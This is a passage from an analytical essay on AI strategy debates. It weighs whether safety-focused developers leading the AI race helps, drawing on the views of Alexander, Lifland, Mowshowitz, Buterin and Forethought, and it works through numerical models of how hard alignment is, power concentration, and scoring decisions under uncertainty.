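Under Plan C, the safety share, S, can be a poor guide to how well the world is placed. If three of four developers are careful but the fourth is level with them, S is 75% and the careful developers have no lead to use. If only one is careful but it is six months ahead, it has that lead to use even though S is 25%. Weighting S by capability helps only a little, because developers' test scores can be close even when one is months ahead.

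Lifland doubts that any available lead is long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would add before AI can fully automate AI research.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research | About 2 months |
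| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run | 2 to 3 days |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But they suggest that a company can make a real sacrifice, and so qualify as safety-focused, while giving the world very little extra time.

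People with different fears also draw opposite conclusions from a long lead. Alexander thinks a careful company that is a year ahead has a year to make its AI safe, while Forethought worries that a company that far ahead could keep its best systems to itself and use them to gain control.

### How hard alignment is

The safety share matters most if alignment is neither easy nor almost impossible. Suppose a higher share raises from 20% to 40% the chance that a careful developer builds superintelligence first, but the extra competition lowers the overall chance of a safe outcome by half a percentage point. The table uses invented chances of success.

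| Alignment | Careful developer succeeds | Careless developer succeeds | Net effect of the higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 98% | −0.3 points |
| Moderately hard | 80% | 40% | +7.5 points |
| Very hard | 2% | 1% | −0.3 points |

Having a careful developer win makes little difference if alignment is easy, because a careless one would probably succeed too, or if it is very hard, because a careful one would probably fail. In both cases, the harm from extra competition outweighs the small benefit. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both oppose founding a safety-focused developer, while someone in between supports it.

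Alexander is somewhere in between. He puts the overall probability of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. They disagree about the value of a careful leader mostly because they disagree about how much work remains.

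Mowshowitz adds that even if a workable method exists, companies might apply it badly, or they might align their AI successfully and then use it in ways that leave humanity doomed. Because of these possibilities, he respects estimates above 90% for the probability of doom, although he is very uncertain himself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he applies the same point to Anthropic. He argues that if the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, encouraging rivals to copy them does little to make up for encouraging them to race. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in first place.

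### Whom to trust

Trust in the leading developers changes the sign of both the count and the share. If the two remaining developers in the mild race are trustworthy enough to reduce q(2) from 0.4 to 0.15, fewer developers are better when d is below 0.40, rather than only when it is below 0.07. People who know a company's leaders may accept a q(2) of 0.15 more readily than people who know them only from the news.

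In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this kind of trust. He compares Plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to race ahead. He says Alexander's version is more thoughtful but almost the same in practice. Both plans call for the good people to build dangerous AI first so that they can deal with the bad people later.

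He supports this with a distinction from one of Alexander's own early essays. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for good and bad people, while an asymmetric one, such as logical argument, works better for those who are right. Racing to build AI is symmetric, since a company with bad values can do it just as well. A defender of Plan C can reply that refusing to race isn't neutral, because it favours careless developers if they continue. That reply is stronger if nobody can constrain the careless developers, but it still requires outsiders to know which developers are careful.

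### Scoring a decision under uncertainty

A judge who doesn't know which worldview is right can average the expected losses. Let c be the probability she gives to the dangerous race, with the rest going to the mild one. Adding a third developer changes the expected loss by 0.22 − 0.163d in the dangerous race and 0.02 − 0.293d in the mild one. Two developers are better on average if

c(0.22 − 0.163d) + (1 − c)(0.02 − 0.293d) > 0

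| Badness of power concentration, d | Fewer is better if c is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 1.5 | Never |

This method can give a lot of influence to views the judge thinks are probably wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that d is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 5, perhaps because a permanent dictatorship might cause suffering worse than extinction. The less likely value raises her average d to 0.59, so she would need to be 55% confident in the dangerous race, rather than 4%, to prefer two developers.

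The verdict also depends on which alternatives the judge compares. Suppose she is 90% sure that P is 98% with two developers and 99% with three, and gives the remaining 10% to the mild race. With d at 0.5, she should prefer three developers, because the view she favors puts only one percentage point between two and three. But if the decision could also help to stop development altogether, that same view would dominate her verdict. Scoring a protest campaign only by whether it closed one company would therefore leave out the main reason pessimists supported it, which was to help stop development altogether.

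An average also hides useful information. A conditional verdict, such as "good if the race is mild or d is above 1.35", lets readers with different beliefs apply their own numbers and shows which further evidence would settle the question.

The date of a decision should affect its score. According to Alexander, most people in AI safety thought until about 2023 that a global pause was very unlikely, so they prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT, the public paid more attention to AI and a pause looked more likely. Someone who helped found a careful company in 2021 may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence at the time, even if the company later made a pause harder. A judge can call the decision sensible and the result bad, but can't make that distinction from a change in N or S.

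Some decisions do well under several worldviews. Forethought recommends work on better security and on preventing secret loyalties because both would help whether there were one project or many. Amodei and Lifland both want the law to require outside evaluators, even though Lifland wants a pause that Amodei rejects. A donor who funds such work may change neither N nor S, in which case the indicator would not reflect the donor's contribution.

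### Flattering readings

Because so many of the numbers are uncertain, people can easily choose a worldview that justifies what they have already done. Someone who funded a third developer can say the race is mild, and someone who tried to shut one down can say it is dangerous, without either claiming anything clearly false. They don't need to be dishonest either, since people who thought the race was mild were more likely to fund a developer in the first place.

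Money makes the problem worse because the people who know most about whether founding Anthropic was wise include its founders, staff and early investors, and the company's share sale in November gave them a large financial stake in its success. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. That makes his judgement harder to dismiss as self-interested, though he could still be wrong.

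Critics' reputations also depend on the pessimistic reading, much as a founder's depends on the optimistic one. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a bestseller whose thesis implies that no developer can succeed, and people who turned down jobs at Anthropic may want to believe that they were right to refuse.

According to *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, people usually base the belief that superintelligence is inevitable on some mixture of capitalism, competitive pressure, weak regulation and China. This belief is especially convenient for developers, because if AI would have arrived anyway, nobody who helped to build it has to feel responsible. But inevitability alone doesn't excuse making it arrive sooner, since even a few extra years could be useful for safety work.

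People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Amodei writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its track record validates its overall strategy, because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure has sometimes forced it to act. A fair test would count the occasions when Anthropic chose revenue or speed over its mission, but outsiders rarely learn about those.

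One precaution is to say in advance what would change the verdict. Forethought did this by listing the ways its preference for several projects could be mistaken. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment would be easier to check if he also said what evidence would convince him.

Buterin suggests another precaution, a version of the golden rule in which people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He warns that anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy", and he has only medium confidence in his own arguments. His rule is a useful check for people who want a careful company to lead AI development. If a Chinese company said it had to race ahead because it was more responsible than Anthropic, they would ask for proof, and they should be able to offer the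 same kind of proof for Anthropic.
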